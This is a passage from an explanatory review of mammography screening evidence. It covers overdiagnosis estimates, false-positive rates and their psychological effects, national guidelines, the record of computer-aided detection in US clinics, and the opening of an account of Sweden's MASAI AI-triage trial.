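Gøtzsche calls this censorship, but some of the objections he quotes are reasonable. The editors cited a 2024 review for the Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care, which had rated the Canadian trials at high risk of bias in how they assigned women. They also objected that the preprint started from the idea that screening has no benefit and did not consider that it "may actually have benefit not detected". Gøtzsche compares that to the excuses of alternative medicine. But the preprint's own estimate for the adequate trials is 0.90, with a range from 0.79 to 1.02, which allows for an undetected benefit.

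The editors also objected to the word overdiagnosis, arguing that nobody knows how many of the extra diagnoses are overdiagnoses. Gøtzsche replies that nobody can identify the women whose lives screening saves either, and that trials exist to measure such effects in groups. He is right, and Cochrane's own review of prostate screening discusses overdiagnosis by name, as the limbic reported in *Cochrane u-turn finds prostate cancer screening has benefit*. But the preprint goes too far when it labels the whole excess of diagnoses after seven to nine years as overdiagnosis, because part of it may be due to lead time.

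According to Gøtzsche, one editor warned that publication might set off a "potentially damaging firestorm of misinformation". That is a reason to word a review carefully, but it has no bearing on whether the results are correct. The authors' conclusions did harden against screening over the years. In 2001 they asked women and policy makers to consider the findings carefully. In 2013 they thought it time to reassess whether any age group should have universal screening, and in 2024 they wrote that screening does not meet the criteria for a population programme. Meanwhile, the estimate from their preferred trials moved from 3% fewer breast cancer deaths to 10% fewer. They justify their stronger conclusion by citing better treatment, which leaves fewer deaths for screening to prevent, and studies of national programmes that found more overdiagnosis than the trials had.

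Cochrane's website still carries the 2013 edition of the review, in which Gøtzsche and Jørgensen estimate that for every 2,000 women invited to screening, one death is avoided and ten women are treated unnecessarily.

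## How much overdiagnosis and how many false alarms

The Cochrane review estimated that screening overdiagnoses ten women for every death it avoids. A review commissioned by the British government and published in 2012 put the number at three, based on largely the same trials. It was the work of the Independent UK Panel on Breast Cancer Screening, chaired by the epidemiologist Michael Marmot. Later estimates run from almost no overdiagnosis to more than half of all breast cancers in the age group, mostly because researchers count overdiagnosis differently.

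### The British panel

The panel pooled the trials, found a 20% reduction in deaths from breast cancer, and applied that figure to British women. It estimated that 43 of every 10,000 women invited to screening for 20 years from age 50 would avoid dying of breast cancer.

Overdiagnosis was harder to estimate, because doing so requires a control group that stays unscreened. *Breast cancer screening and overdiagnosis*, by Bulliard, Beau and colleagues, explains that for ethical reasons, most trials offered screening to their control groups at the end. The panel therefore relied on the Malmö trial and the two Canadian trials, which had not.

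The panel calculated that the excess cancers in the invited groups made up 11% of all cancers diagnosed in those groups by the end of follow-up, and 19% of those diagnosed during the screening period. The second figure is closer to what a woman deciding about screening wants to know. It fits the panel's main estimate that 681 of the 10,000 women would be diagnosed with breast cancer during the 20 years, and that 129 of those 681 would be overdiagnosed.

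Voss and colleagues, who included the Cochrane author Jørgensen, got an even higher percentage by using a third denominator, only the cancers found at screening. In Malmö, 780 women in the invited group and 698 in a control group of almost the same size developed breast cancer. The excess of about 83 is 11% of all cancers in the invited group but 28% of the 298 found at screening. In Canada, the excess was 24% of the cancers found at screening but less than 4% of all cancers, because the long follow-up added thousands of cases unrelated to the trial's mammograms.

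Cochrane's figures amount to five deaths avoided and 50 women overdiagnosed per 10,000, against the panel's 43 and 129. The panel's larger mortality reduction (20% instead of 15%) explains only a small part of the gap in deaths. Most of the gap arises because the panel counts 20 years of screening instead of ten and includes older ages, when more women die of breast cancer.

Researchers on both sides have objected to the panel's estimate of overdiagnosis. Voss and colleagues argue that some control women had mammograms anyway, which hides some of the overdiagnosis. Others think the trials are unsuitable for estimating it. One analysis of the Malmö trial estimated overdiagnosis at 10%, and a later, refined analysis estimated it at 1%. Chance alone makes the 28% estimate for Malmö imprecise, with a confidence interval from 4% to 52%.

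### What the length of follow-up does

One of the lowest estimates comes from England. *A case–control study to evaluate the impact of the breast screening programme* (Blyuss, Dibden and colleagues, 2022) compared 57,493 women who had breast cancer with 105,653 women of the same age and area who did not, looking at when each woman had last attended screening. In the year after a screen, women were 2.3 times as likely to be diagnosed as women who had never attended. In the second year they were 60% less likely, because screening had already found the cancers that would otherwise have appeared then. After about seven years the difference had gone.

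The team combined these ratios with national cancer rates to follow two imaginary groups of women from age 50 to 77. One group attends all seven screens between 50 and 68, and the other attends none. The totals from the study's year-by-year figures depend heavily on when the counting stops. The last column assumes that each screen finds eight cancers per 1,000 women, the rate the researchers give for England, or 56 per 1,000 over seven screens.

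| Counting stops at age | Extra cancers per 1,000 screened women | Share of all their cancers so far | Share of cancers found at screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69 | 11.0 | 14% | 20% |
| 73 | 5.0 | 6% | 9% |
| 77 | 2.3 | 2% | 4% |

A researcher who stopped at 69 and divided by the cancers found at screening would report 20% overdiagnosis. One who waited until 77 and divided by all cancers would report 2%. Both would be describing the same women. (The published excess at 77 is 2.6 per 1,000, apparently because two digits changed places in a subtraction.)

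Blyuss and colleagues estimate that 3.7% of the cancers found at screening are overdiagnosed, or 9.5% without their correction for self-selection. They made the correction because women who had last attended more than nine years earlier still had 5% more breast cancer than women who had never attended. Screening was unlikely to have caused that difference so much later, so they took it as a sign that women who attend are at higher risk to begin with, and reduced all the ratios accordingly. The reasoning is sound, but the true difference could be zero. The corrected estimate also has a confidence interval from 0.8% to 17.4%, so overdiagnosis could be far more common than their phrase "little if any" suggests.

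The gap narrowed in the same way among real women in a randomised trial in Mumbai, where staff screened by examining breasts by hand, without mammography. *Effect of screening by clinical breast examination on breast cancer incidence* reports 198 cancers in the screened group and 151 in the control group when screening ended. After a median of 18 years the counts were 640 and 655, so the whole excess had been lead time. But examination by hand finds only tumours large enough to feel, and the harmless ones that worry critics of mammography are mostly smaller.

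### One Danish county, many answers

Denmark seemed ideal for measuring overdiagnosis because for many years only about a fifth of the population lived in areas with organised screening. *Overdiagnosis in organised mammography screening in Denmark* (Jørgensen, Zahl and Gøtzsche, 2009) compared cancer rates in areas with and without screening, before and after screening began. It found 35% overdiagnosis among women aged 50 to 69, before adjusting for the later drop in cancers among older women.

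Bulliard and colleagues report a very different result for Funen, one of the Danish counties that began screening early. Researchers there used individual records to follow women for at least eight years after they had passed the screening age, and compared them with women in counties without screening. They estimated that 1% of invasive cancers were overdiagnosed. The team then reanalysed the Funen data using the designs of five other studies that had reported at least 20%. These estimates ranged from 13% to 55%, with one design by Jørgensen and Gøtzsche giving 27% and another giving 40 to 55%.

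This is strong evidence that the high estimates result from study design. The five studies looked for the later drop in cancers among women above the screening age. When a programme is new, most women over 70 have had few or no screens, so the drop among them is smaller than it will eventually be. The studies therefore counted all of the early rise in diagnoses but only part of the later drop.

The Funen cohort is weaker evidence that the true figure is 1%. The women were already 59 to 70 when first invited, so they went through only part of the programme. The analysis also left out DCIS, which many researchers suspect contributes heavily to overdiagnosis. Its confidence interval runs from 9% fewer cancers with screening to 12% more, which includes the British panel's 11%. Bulliard and colleagues' broader conclusion, that overdiagnosis accounts for less than 10% of invasive cancers in women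 aged 50 to 69, is easier to accept.

### Modelling how tumours grow

Screening is so widespread in the United States that no suitable unscreened group exists for comparison. *Estimation of Breast Cancer Overdiagnosis in a U.S. Breast Screening Cohort* (Ryser, Lange and colleagues, 2022) therefore used a mathematical model of the disease. Its data came from 35,986 women, who had 82,677 mammograms and 718 breast cancers.

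The model has four unknowns: how often tumours arise at each age, what share of them never progress, how long the others take to cause symptoms, and how often a mammogram detects a tumour. Each combination predicts a pattern of cancers found at screening and between screens. For example, many cancers at a first screen and few soon afterwards suggest that tumours cause no symptoms for a long time. The researchers searched for the combinations that best matched the pattern seen in the women. In the best fit, tumours that progress spend an average of 6.6 years without symptoms, and 4.5% of tumours never progress.

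The team then added American death rates and simulated screening every two years from 50 to 74. Of the cancers found at screening, 15.4% were overdiagnosed, or about one in seven, with an uncertainty range from 9.4% to 26.5%. Tumours that would never have progressed made up 6.1% of the cancers found at screening. Another 9.3% were progressing, but the women would have died of something else before noticing them. This second group grows with age, which raises the overdiagnosed share from 11.5% at a first screen at 50 to 23.6% at a last screen at 74.

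Ryser's division of overdiagnosis into two parts helps to explain why another model produced an estimate close to zero. *Overdiagnosis in the population-based organized breast cancer screening program* covers Stockholm from 1989 to 2014 and estimates that 36 of 8,305 invasive cancers found at screening (0.43%) would not have progressed. It leaves out DCIS and women who would have died of another cause first, so it measures only part of what most people mean by overdiagnosis. Even that part is very uncertain, as Ryser and colleagues' range for tumours that never progress is 0.2% to 20.1%.

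Bulliard and colleagues describe an Australian model that counts both kinds. It estimates overdiagnosis at 11.6% of the cancers found at screening, equivalent to 4.9% of all invasive cancers in women aged 50 to 69, including women who do not attend screening.

These percentages are averages over every cancer that screening finds. A tumour that only a more sensitive reader notices would probably take longer to cause symptoms, so the woman is more likely to die of something else first. Overdiagnosis is therefore likely to be more common than average among these extra cancers, but none of these studies measured how common.

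### Overdiagnosis set against deaths prevented

The ratio of overdiagnosed women to deaths prevented varies even more than the percentages, because researchers disagree about both numbers. *Absolute numbers of lives saved and overdiagnosis in breast cancer screening* uses Swedish trial data to estimate 8.8 lives saved and 4.3 women overdiagnosed per 1,000 women screened over 20 years. *Benefits and harms of breast cancer screening*, a cohort study, estimates 1.25 overdiagnosed women for each death avoided by the age of 85. It also cites the European working group EUROSCREEN, which found seven to nine deaths avoided and four women overdiagnosed per 1,000.

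*Screening for breast cancer* (Bennett, Shaver and colleagues, 2024), the evidence review for the Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care, gives more cautious figures. It keeps the trials' 15% reduction in breast cancer deaths, which means 0.5 fewer deaths per 1,000 women in their fifties over ten years. The trials also show 1.9 extra cancers per 1,000 in this age group.

| Estimate | Deaths prevented per 1,000 women | Women overdiagnosed per 1,000 | Overdiagnosed per death prevented |
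|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane authors, 10 years | 0.5 | 5 | 10 |
| Bennett and colleagues, trials, ages 50–59 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 4 |
| UK panel, 20 years | 4.3 | 12.9 | 3 |
| EUROSCREEN, ages 50–69 | 7–9 | 4 | about 0.5 |
| Swedish trial data, 20 years | 8.8 | 4.3 | about 0.5 |

Bennett and colleagues' review could support almost any ratio in the table, depending on the studies included. When the reviewers left out the trials with a high risk of bias, the excess of cancers among women in their fifties doubled to nearly four per 1,000, or eight per death prevented. When they used observational studies instead, the deaths prevented tripled and the excess fell to 0.3 per 1,000, so screening prevented four or five deaths for each woman overdiagnosed. They rated the certainty of all this evidence as low or very low.

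Observational studies of benefit usually compare women who attend screening with women who don't. The two groups differ in ways that affect survival, so the large reductions in deaths these studies report are probably overstated. The trials are less prone to this bias, but they are old and treatment has changed since. The panel's ratio of three to one is a reasonable middle figure, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of three in either direction.

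### How often screening raises a false alarm

False alarms are much easier to count, and the main uncertainty is how they affect women. Singh, Pitkäniemi and colleagues (2016) followed 413,611 women in Finland from their first invitation at about 50 (*Cumulative risk of false positive test in relation to breast symptoms*). The first visit ended in a false positive for 4.1% of them, and later visits for between 1.4% and 2.2%. The corresponding Norwegian figures in *Quality‐adjusted life years in the presence and absence of organized mammographic screening* are 4.5% and 2.5%. Radiologists have no earlier images for comparison at a first visit, which may help explain the higher rates.

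American rates are several times higher. Ho, Bissell and colleagues (2022), in *Cumulative Probability of False-Positive Results After 10 Years of Screening*, analysed almost three million examinations. They excluded each woman's first examination, at which American radiologists recall about one woman in five. False positives still occurred in 9.0% of ordinary digital mammograms and 7.6% of examinations with tomosynthesis, which combines X-ray images from several angles into a layered picture.

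The risk adds up over a lifetime of screening. European studies usually give it for ten screens, which take about 20 years, while American studies usually give it for ten years. *Risk of breast cancer after false‐positive results in mammographic screening* cites a pooled European estimate of 20% over ten screens. The next table compares the risk over ten years in both places.

| Over ten years | Number of screens | Women with at least one false positive |
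|---|---|---|
| Finland, every two years | 5 | 11% |
| United States, every two years | 5 | 36% (tomosynthesis) to 38% (digital) |
| United States, every year | 10 | 50% (tomosynthesis) to 56% (digital) |

Age and breast density affect the rate of false alarms more than the type of machine does. With yearly digital mammograms, 68% of American women in their forties would have a false alarm within ten years, compared with 47% of women in their seventies. Dense breasts contain a lot of glandular tissue, which looks white on an X-ray, as tumours do. With yearly tomosynthesis, 67% of women in their forties with extremely dense breasts would have a false alarm, compared with 31% of those with almost entirely fatty breasts.

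More imaging resolves most false alarms. In the American data, about 12 in every 1,000 digital mammograms led to a biopsy recommendation for a woman who turned out not to have cancer, more than twice the German rate of five. Over ten years, 11 or 12% of women screened every year and just under 7% of those screened every two years receive such a recommendation. Needle biopsies are generally safe. Open surgical biopsies are riskier, and Wang and colleagues give rates of 4 to 6% for infection and 2 to 10% for bleeding into the tissue.

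When radiologists consider a finding probably harmless, they ask some women to come back in six months instead of having a biopsy. Ho and colleagues estimate that about 17% of American women screened every year, and 10% of those screened every two years, will get this request at least once in ten years without having cancer.

### What a false alarm does to a woman

Women are seriously distressed while they wait for the result. *Study Finds Many Women Experience Long-Term Psychosocial Consequences of False-Positive Screening Mammography*, in The ASCO Post, describes a Danish study in which 88% of women with a false positive had felt dejected before they got the all-clear, 83% had felt anxious and 53% had slept badly. For *Psychosocial consequences among women with false-positive results after mammography screening in Norway*, Solbjør, Forsmo and colleagues (2018) sent women questionnaires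 when they were recalled, and those who turned out to be healthy scored no differently from those who had cancer.

Researchers disagree about how long the effects of a false positive last. In the Norwegian study, most of them faded within six months. On an anxiety scale from 0 to 18, women with a false positive initially scored 2.7 points higher than women with a normal result, then 1.9 points higher after one month and 0.5 after six. Two differences were still statistically significant at six months: women with a false positive examined their own breasts more often and reported more change in their "existential values" (how they thought about life). Only 52 women with a false positive were still responding by then, so the study could easily have missed smaller effects.

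The Danish researchers found longer-lasting harm. *Long-term psychosocial consequences of false-positive screening mammography* (2013) describes a study that followed 454 women with abnormal mammograms for three years. Six months after the all-clear, women with false positives reported changes in existential values and inner calm as great as those reported by women with breast cancer. After three years, they still reported worse psychosocial consequences than women with normal mammograms. In *Waiting time and the psychosocial consequences of false-positive mammography*, another analysis of Danish women, Heleno, Siersma and Brodersen (2015) found that the effects declined over time and were not significantly worse in women who had waited longer for the all-clear.

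In an American study, by contrast, Anna Tosteson of Dartmouth and her colleagues telephoned women shortly after screening and again a year later. They described the effect of a false positive on anxiety as "measurable, small, and transient", according to The ASCO Post's *False-Positive Screening Mammograms Associated With Short-Term Anxiety*.

The questionnaires account for much of this disagreement. Tosteson's team used six questions about general anxiety. The Danes and Norwegians used a long questionnaire designed for women who have had breast screening, with questions on sleep, sexuality, breast self-examination and outlook on life. A woman can be calm in general and still dread her next mammogram, and only the screening-specific questionnaire would pick that up. But any change raises the score on its scale for existential values, even a welcome one, so a woman who has come to value her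 life more counts as strongly affected.

A Norwegian study suggests that both descriptions are partly right. In *Quality of life following a false positive mammogram*, Gram, Lund and Slenker (1990) interviewed 126 women 18 months after a false positive. They found that 29% were anxious about breast cancer, compared with 13% of women who had had a normal result. Seven called the false positive the worst thing they had ever experienced, but most looked back on it as one of many minor stresses, and their quality of life at the time of the interview was the same as other women's. For most women, a false alarm means some bad days or weeks, but a minority worry about breast cancer for a year or more.

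The worry that remains has some basis. *Breast Cancer Incidence After a False-Positive Mammography Result*, a Swedish study of almost half a million women, found that 11.3% of those with a false positive developed breast cancer within 20 years, against 7.3% of the others. A false positive is therefore also a mild warning, though most women who get one will never have the disease.

### Whether women come back

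In the 1990 study, 98% of the women said they would attend again, and Tosteson's team found no drop in women's intention to be screened. But actual attendance was lower after a false positive in an analysis of more than 3.5 million American screens that Wang and colleagues cite. After a normal result, 77% of women returned. After a false positive, 67% returned if they had been recommended a biopsy and 61% if they had been asked to come back early for more images.

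Some women who seem to drop out of screening are having mammograms elsewhere. *Predictors of re-attendance at biennial screening mammography following a false positive referral* covers 13,597 Dutch women. After a false positive, 81% returned to the screening programme, or 91% counting those who had follow-up mammograms in hospital. Women were less likely to return to the programme if the false alarm came at their first screen or involved an invasive test such as a biopsy.

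In another study that Wang and colleagues cite, a false positive reduced attendance at the next round by only about 3%, but the women who stayed away had three times the odds of an interval cancer. False alarms that keep women from returning also reduce the benefit of screening.

### False alarms for each death prevented

In Norway, 1,000 women invited to screening from age 50 to 69 have about 147 false positives between them. If screening prevents 4.3 deaths per 1,000, as the British panel estimated, European women have roughly 34 false alarms and three overdiagnoses for each death prevented.

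### National guidelines

The exchange is less favourable for younger women, which is why guidelines disagree most about women in their forties. According to Bennett and colleagues, screening 1,000 women in this age group for ten years prevents 0.27 breast cancer deaths and produces about two extra cancer diagnoses. At the American rates that Ho and colleagues found, between 460 and 490 of them would have a false alarm if they attended every two years. For women in their sixties, the figures are 0.65 deaths prevented and about 300 women with a false alarm. In other words, each death prevented comes with some 1,700 false alarms or more in the younger group and fewer than 500 in the older one. (Observational studies suggest about three times as many deaths prevented at both ages.)

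In 2024 the US Preventive Services Task Force nevertheless recommended screening every two years from age 40 to 74. In a draft the same year, the Canadian task force suggested screening every two to three years from 50 to 74, left the choice to women in their forties, and advised against screening from 75. The two bodies had largely the same trials to work from, but they differ over how far to trust the more favourable observational studies and whether a small benefit justifies recommending screening or only offering it.

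Wang and colleagues' survey of national guidelines shows the same split in guidance from 2025. Cancer Australia invites women aged 50 to 74 every two years and lets those in their forties attend if they wish. The National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of American cancer centres, supports screening every year from 40. Yearly screening is hard to defend on the evidence about harms. It raises the ten-year risk of a false positive by 14 to 18 percentage points, and Ho and colleagues cite research showing that most women benefit about as much from screening every two years.

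Guideline bodies have been stricter with tests that find additional cancers. For every 1,000 women screened in a Japanese trial, adding ultrasound to mammography raised the number of cancers detected from three to five, but it also caused 37 more false positives and 27 more biopsies. The US task force considers the evidence insufficient to recommend ultrasound or magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) after a clear mammogram. The Canadian draft advises against both for women at moderate risk who have dense breasts. Cancer Australia accepts that tomosynthesis may find more cancers but says nobody has shown that it saves more lives.

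The European Society of Breast Imaging recommends offering MRI to women with extremely dense breasts. Adding MRI to mammography halved interval cancers in this group, from about 5.0 to 2.5 per 1,000 screens, but also caused about 80 false positives per 1,000, or 32 for each interval cancer avoided.

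## Computer-aided detection in the United States

American clinics adopted computer-aided detection, software that marked suspicious spots on mammograms, much faster than guideline bodies have accepted ultrasound or MRI. The programs date from 1998 and worked differently from today's neural networks. Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, stopped paying for them separately in 2018. Computer-aided detection is still the best-documented case of software entering routine breast screening before anyone knew what it did for women.

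### How it worked

In June 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, approved ImageChecker, made by R2 Technology of California. Mammograms were still on film, so a laser first scanned them into a computer. The program then searched for possible signs of cancer and displayed the images on small monitors with markers over the suspicious areas.

The radiologist was supposed to read the films in the usual way, then switch on the markers and look again at the marked areas to catch oversights. The FDA (1998) estimated that screening missed 20 cancers for every 80 it found. In about half of the 20, the radiologist had overlooked visible signs, and the other half looked benign. The agency said ImageChecker raised detection from about 80 cancers in 100 to almost 88, so the software would have to catch about eight of the ten overlooked cancers.

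Radiologists who had already found something suspicious were instructed to recall the woman even if the software did not mark it. Under these instructions, the software, like an added AI reader, could add recalls but not prevent them.

### The evidence for approval

The FDA relied on R2's own studies of more than 40,000 mammograms and on the unanimous endorsement of an advisory panel, according to The Gray Sheet's *R2's ImageChecker CAD Unanimously Endorsed By Radiology Panel*. Most of the evidence for such software came from running it on old mammograms of women known to have cancer and checking whether it marked the right spot. For one R2 study, researchers collected more than 1,000 cases of proven cancer from 13 centres, according to AuntMinnie's *R2 Technology highlights journal study* (2000).

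The reasoning is easiest to follow in the file on a competing product, MammoReader, which the FDA approved in January 2002. Innolitics' *SECOND LOOK (P010038)* reproduces the agency's summary. The manufacturer selected 327 women with breast cancer who had an earlier mammogram that a radiologist had passed as normal. Three radiologists compared each woman's old and new images and judged whether the cancer had already been visible and suspicious enough for a recall. By a weighted count of their votes, 109 women had such a cancer. MammoReader marked the cancer in 75 of those women, or 23% of the 327, on mammograms taken an average of 14 months before diagnosis.

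The radiologists knew where the cancer was when they judged the old images, and the FDA conceded that this might have inflated the result. The calculation also assumes that a radiologist in a busy clinic would have picked out the correct marker from the false ones. It counts every earlier diagnosis as a gain, although some of these cancers may have been as curable 14 months later.

A separate test measured false alarms. Ten radiologists read 300 ordinary screening examinations, each reading half with the software and half without. MammoReader put 1,099 marks on these examinations, nearly all false, and the recall rate was 18.1% with the software, compared with 15.1% without it. The FDA judged this increase "acceptable considering the improvement in earlier detection".

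That is 30 more recalls for every 1,000 women. The FDA weighed this harm against the benefit of finding more cancers, but did not say how many additional cancers would justify the recalls. It also could not have estimated from the two tests how many to expect, because every woman in the first had cancer and almost none in the second did.

### How Medicare payment spread it

By 2001, American radiologists were reading less than 5% of screening mammograms with computer-aided detection. Medicare raised its payment for the software in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using it on 74% of screening mammograms for women insured by Medicare (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*). Computer-aided detection cost more than $400 million a year. In 2016, more than 92% of imaging facilities used it, according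 to Imaging Technology News (2022).

Computer-aided detection had an appeal besides money. In the United States a single radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so the software offered some of the protection of a second reader without the salary. A British trial of 31,057 women, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), gave this idea some support. One reader with the software found almost as many cancers as two readers without it, at a slightly higher recall rate. But the trial did not test whether adding the software to a single reader, as American clinics were doing, was better than one reader alone.

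### Two studies of real use

Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, and his colleagues published the first large study of that question in 2007. They used records of 429,345 mammograms taken between 1998 and 2002 at 43 facilities in Colorado, New Hampshire and Washington. Seven of the facilities adopted ImageChecker in that period, so the team could compare them before and after adoption.

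Specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and biopsies rose by a fifth. The detection rate barely changed. Sensitivity rose by 3.6 percentage points, but chance could easily explain the increase because only 156 women with cancer had mammograms read with the software. Fenton's team also compared overall accuracy across all 43 facilities, using the probability that a reader would rate a mammogram with cancer as more suspicious than one without cancer. That probability was 0.87 with the software and 0.92 without it.

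*Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (NIH, 2007) reports the research team's estimate that each additional cancer detected came with 156 false recalls and 14 unnecessary biopsies. In the Dutch figures, where radiologists simply recalled women more readily, there were about 12 false recalls for each additional cancer. The estimate of 156 may be too low, because it is close to the figure obtained by treating the uncertain rise in sensitivity as real. The rise in the detection rate was so small that it would imply more than 600 false recalls per additional cancer.

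Supporters of the technology thought the study was flawed. An insurer in Oregon stopped paying for computer-aided detection because of the study and then reversed the decision, according to AuntMinnie's *Oregon CAD flare-up subsides, but questions remain*. Some of the doubts were reasonable, since the radiologists were new to the software and the mammograms were on film. Fenton's 2011 follow-up, which covered 1.6 million mammograms up to 2006, found a much smaller effect. NEJM Clinician reports that specificity fell only from 91.9% to 91.4% at the clinics that adopted the software, or about five more false alarms per 1,000 women, compared with 30 in the first study. Sensitivity still did not improve.

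Constance Lehman's team answered the remaining objections by studying only digital mammograms. Between 2003 and 2009, 271 radiologists read the 625,625 mammograms in the study, using the software for about four in five. The results did not change when the team excluded each radiologist's first year using the software.

| | Fenton's team, before | Fenton's team, after | Lehman and colleagues, without | Lehman and colleagues, with |
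|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Invasive cancers found per 1,000 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| DCIS found per 1,000 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

(Both teams followed women for only a year, which is one reason why sensitivity looks higher here than in Norway.)

By 2009, the software no longer seemed to cause more false alarms, but radiologists using it did not find more cancers either. The only clear difference in Lehman's data was that they found more DCIS. Fenton's team had seen the same tendency, with DCIS rising from 28% to 37% of the cancers among screened women.

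The most worrying result concerned 107 radiologists who had read some mammograms with the software and some without. Their sensitivity was 89.6% without it and 83.3% with it. Lehman and her colleagues rightly advised caution, because this was a subgroup analysis that only just reached statistical significance. At the study's average cancer rate, the readings without software would have included only about 230 cancers. The clinics with and without software may also have differed in other ways. But if the effect was real, some radiologists were not following the instructions, because markers used only to add recalls cannot lower sensitivity.

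### Why the laboratory results did not carry over

Cancer is much rarer in screening than in laboratory tests. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, a test from 2003, 19 radiologists read 120 old mammograms, 31 of them from women who later had interval cancers. With the software, they spotted 42% of those cancers instead of 32%, and they recalled 24% of the healthy women instead of 17%. With cancers this common, the software added about two false alarms for each additional cancer detected, which looks like a very good trade-off.

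In Norway, however, only about two women in 1,000 develop an interval cancer. If the software had the same effects on 1,000 women there, it would find 0.2 more cancers and cause 70 more false alarms, or more than 350 false alarms for each extra cancer found. The real figure would be lower, because radiologists recall fewer women in a clinic than in a test. But the promising laboratory percentages could not have meant the same thing in practice.

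The number of false marks made matters worse. In the most optimistic case Lehman and colleagues consider, the software would help find one more cancer among 1,000 women but would also produce between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks. The radiologist would have to dismiss almost all the false marks and still take the correct one seriously.

Many radiologists seem to have coped by ignoring the software's marks. Lehman's team cites a large laboratory test with digital mammograms in which the software had no effect on the readings. Ignoring the marks would also explain why the additional false alarms faded between Fenton's first study and Lehman's. Readers who had learned to dismiss the marks would have avoided most of the harm but also lost any chance of a benefit.

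Other radiologists may have trusted the software too much, in which case a missing mark can do more harm than a false one. Another study that Lehman's team cites found that radiologists were less likely to judge a visible tumour abnormal if the software had not marked it. This applied to tumours without calcium deposits, which the programs were worse at finding. MammoReader marked 92% of the calcium clusters in one set of screening cancers but only 79% of the other lesions. This difference probably also helps explain the additional DCIS, which often shows on a mammogram as specks of calcium.

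Over-reliance has persisted with newer technology. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists graded 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

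These figures are weak evidence of how often over-reliance causes errors in practice, because no screening programme would use software that is wrong almost a third of the time, and radiologists might soon stop believing it if one did. They do show that experience only partly protects readers from over-reliance. Some readers make the opposite error and reject good advice because it comes from a machine, as five radiology societies warn in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*. Tests of the software alone cannot show which reaction will be more common.

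### Elmore and Lee's warning

Joann Elmore, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Christoph Lee, a radiologist at the University of Washington, wrote in a February 2022 editorial, *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging*, that medicine was failing to learn from its mistake with computer-aided detection and was beginning to repeat it with AI. UW Medicine's *Mammography experts caution against assuming AI’s benefit* adds that radiologists felt pressure to use and promote AI that nobody had yet proven in whole populations of women.

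AuntMinnie's *What lessons can be learned from mammography CAD?* lists four lessons from the editorial, which concern how radiologists and software affect each other, regulatory review, malpractice liability, and payment. Elmore and Lee wanted Medicare to reward "improved patient outcomes, not just improved technical performance in artificial settings", as UCLA Health quotes them. Fenton had gone further in a 2015 commentary on Lehman's study. According to MDedge, he urged Congress to end Medicare coverage of computer-aided detection and wanted society not to invest broadly in any new medical technology until large studies had shown that it worked in practice and was worth its cost.

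### How much of the warning still applies

Defenders of current AI reply that the comparison is out of date. The older programs mostly looked for features that engineers had described in advance, whereas deep-learning systems (neural networks with many layers) learn from past mammograms and make far fewer false marks. In the 2003 laboratory test, the older software marked 82% of the mammograms without cancer. Google's system in London flagged between 7% and 12% of all women. *A deep learning algorithm for reducing false positives in screening mammography* (Pedemonte, Tsue and colleagues, 2022) presents software from the company Whiterabbit.ai designed specifically to reduce false alarms.

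Testing has also improved. MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden, compared AI-supported screening with ordinary screening. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* followed 461,818 women through routine screening in Germany. Nothing comparable existed when the FDA approved ImageChecker. The complaint about "artificial settings" no longer holds for the systems and reading arrangements tested this way, but it still holds for products tested only on old mammograms, even those that use modern neural networks.

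The demand for better patient outcomes is harder to answer. Computer-aided detection is a weak argument for it, because Fenton and Lehman could show that it failed in real clinics using ordinary measures of accuracy. It raised recalls and left detection unchanged, so it was clearly not worth $400 million a year, even without a count of deaths or overdiagnoses. But those measures would not reveal whether the additional cancers a system found were all harmless, and Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026), in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, caution that a higher detection rate need not mean fewer recurrences or deaths. The additional DCIS in the American data is a reason to take that possibility seriously, and reducing false marks does not rule it out.

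Elmore and Lee are also right about payment. Medicare kept paying separately for computer-aided detection for 11 years after Fenton's first study, and by then almost every clinic had bought the software. Evidence on outcomes would have been far more useful in 2002, before the payments rose.

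## The MASAI trial in Sweden

The best evidence on AI triage comes from the randomised trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). Kristina Lång, a radiologist at Lund University, led the trial at four screening sites in southern Sweden. Her team published an interim safety analysis in 2023, a full count of the cancers found at screening in 2025, and the results on interval cancers in January 2026.

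### Who took part and who read the mammograms

Between April 2021 and December 2022, 106,106 women came for screening at the four sites, and 172 opted out of the trial. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) covers the other 105,934. Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 every 18 to 24 months. The women in the trial were younger than those in the German and Norwegian programmes, with a median age of 54 and nearly 38% under 50. About 2% were screened every year, mostly because they had already had breast cancer.

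After a radiographer took the images, the hospital's image archive randomly assigned each examination to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading. The women did not know their group, but the radiologists did. Sixteen radiologists read for both groups, and each rolled a die before a session to decide which group to read, so that the better readers would not be concentrated in one group. Knowing the group may still have affected how carefully the radiologists read.

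The software was Transpara 1.7.0, made by the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical. It scored each examination in the AI group from 1 to 10, and ScreenPoint had calibrated it so that about a tenth of examinations would receive each score.

| Score | Risk | Radiologists reading | Marks on the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | low | one | no |
| 8–9 | intermediate | one | yes |
| 10 | high | two | yes |
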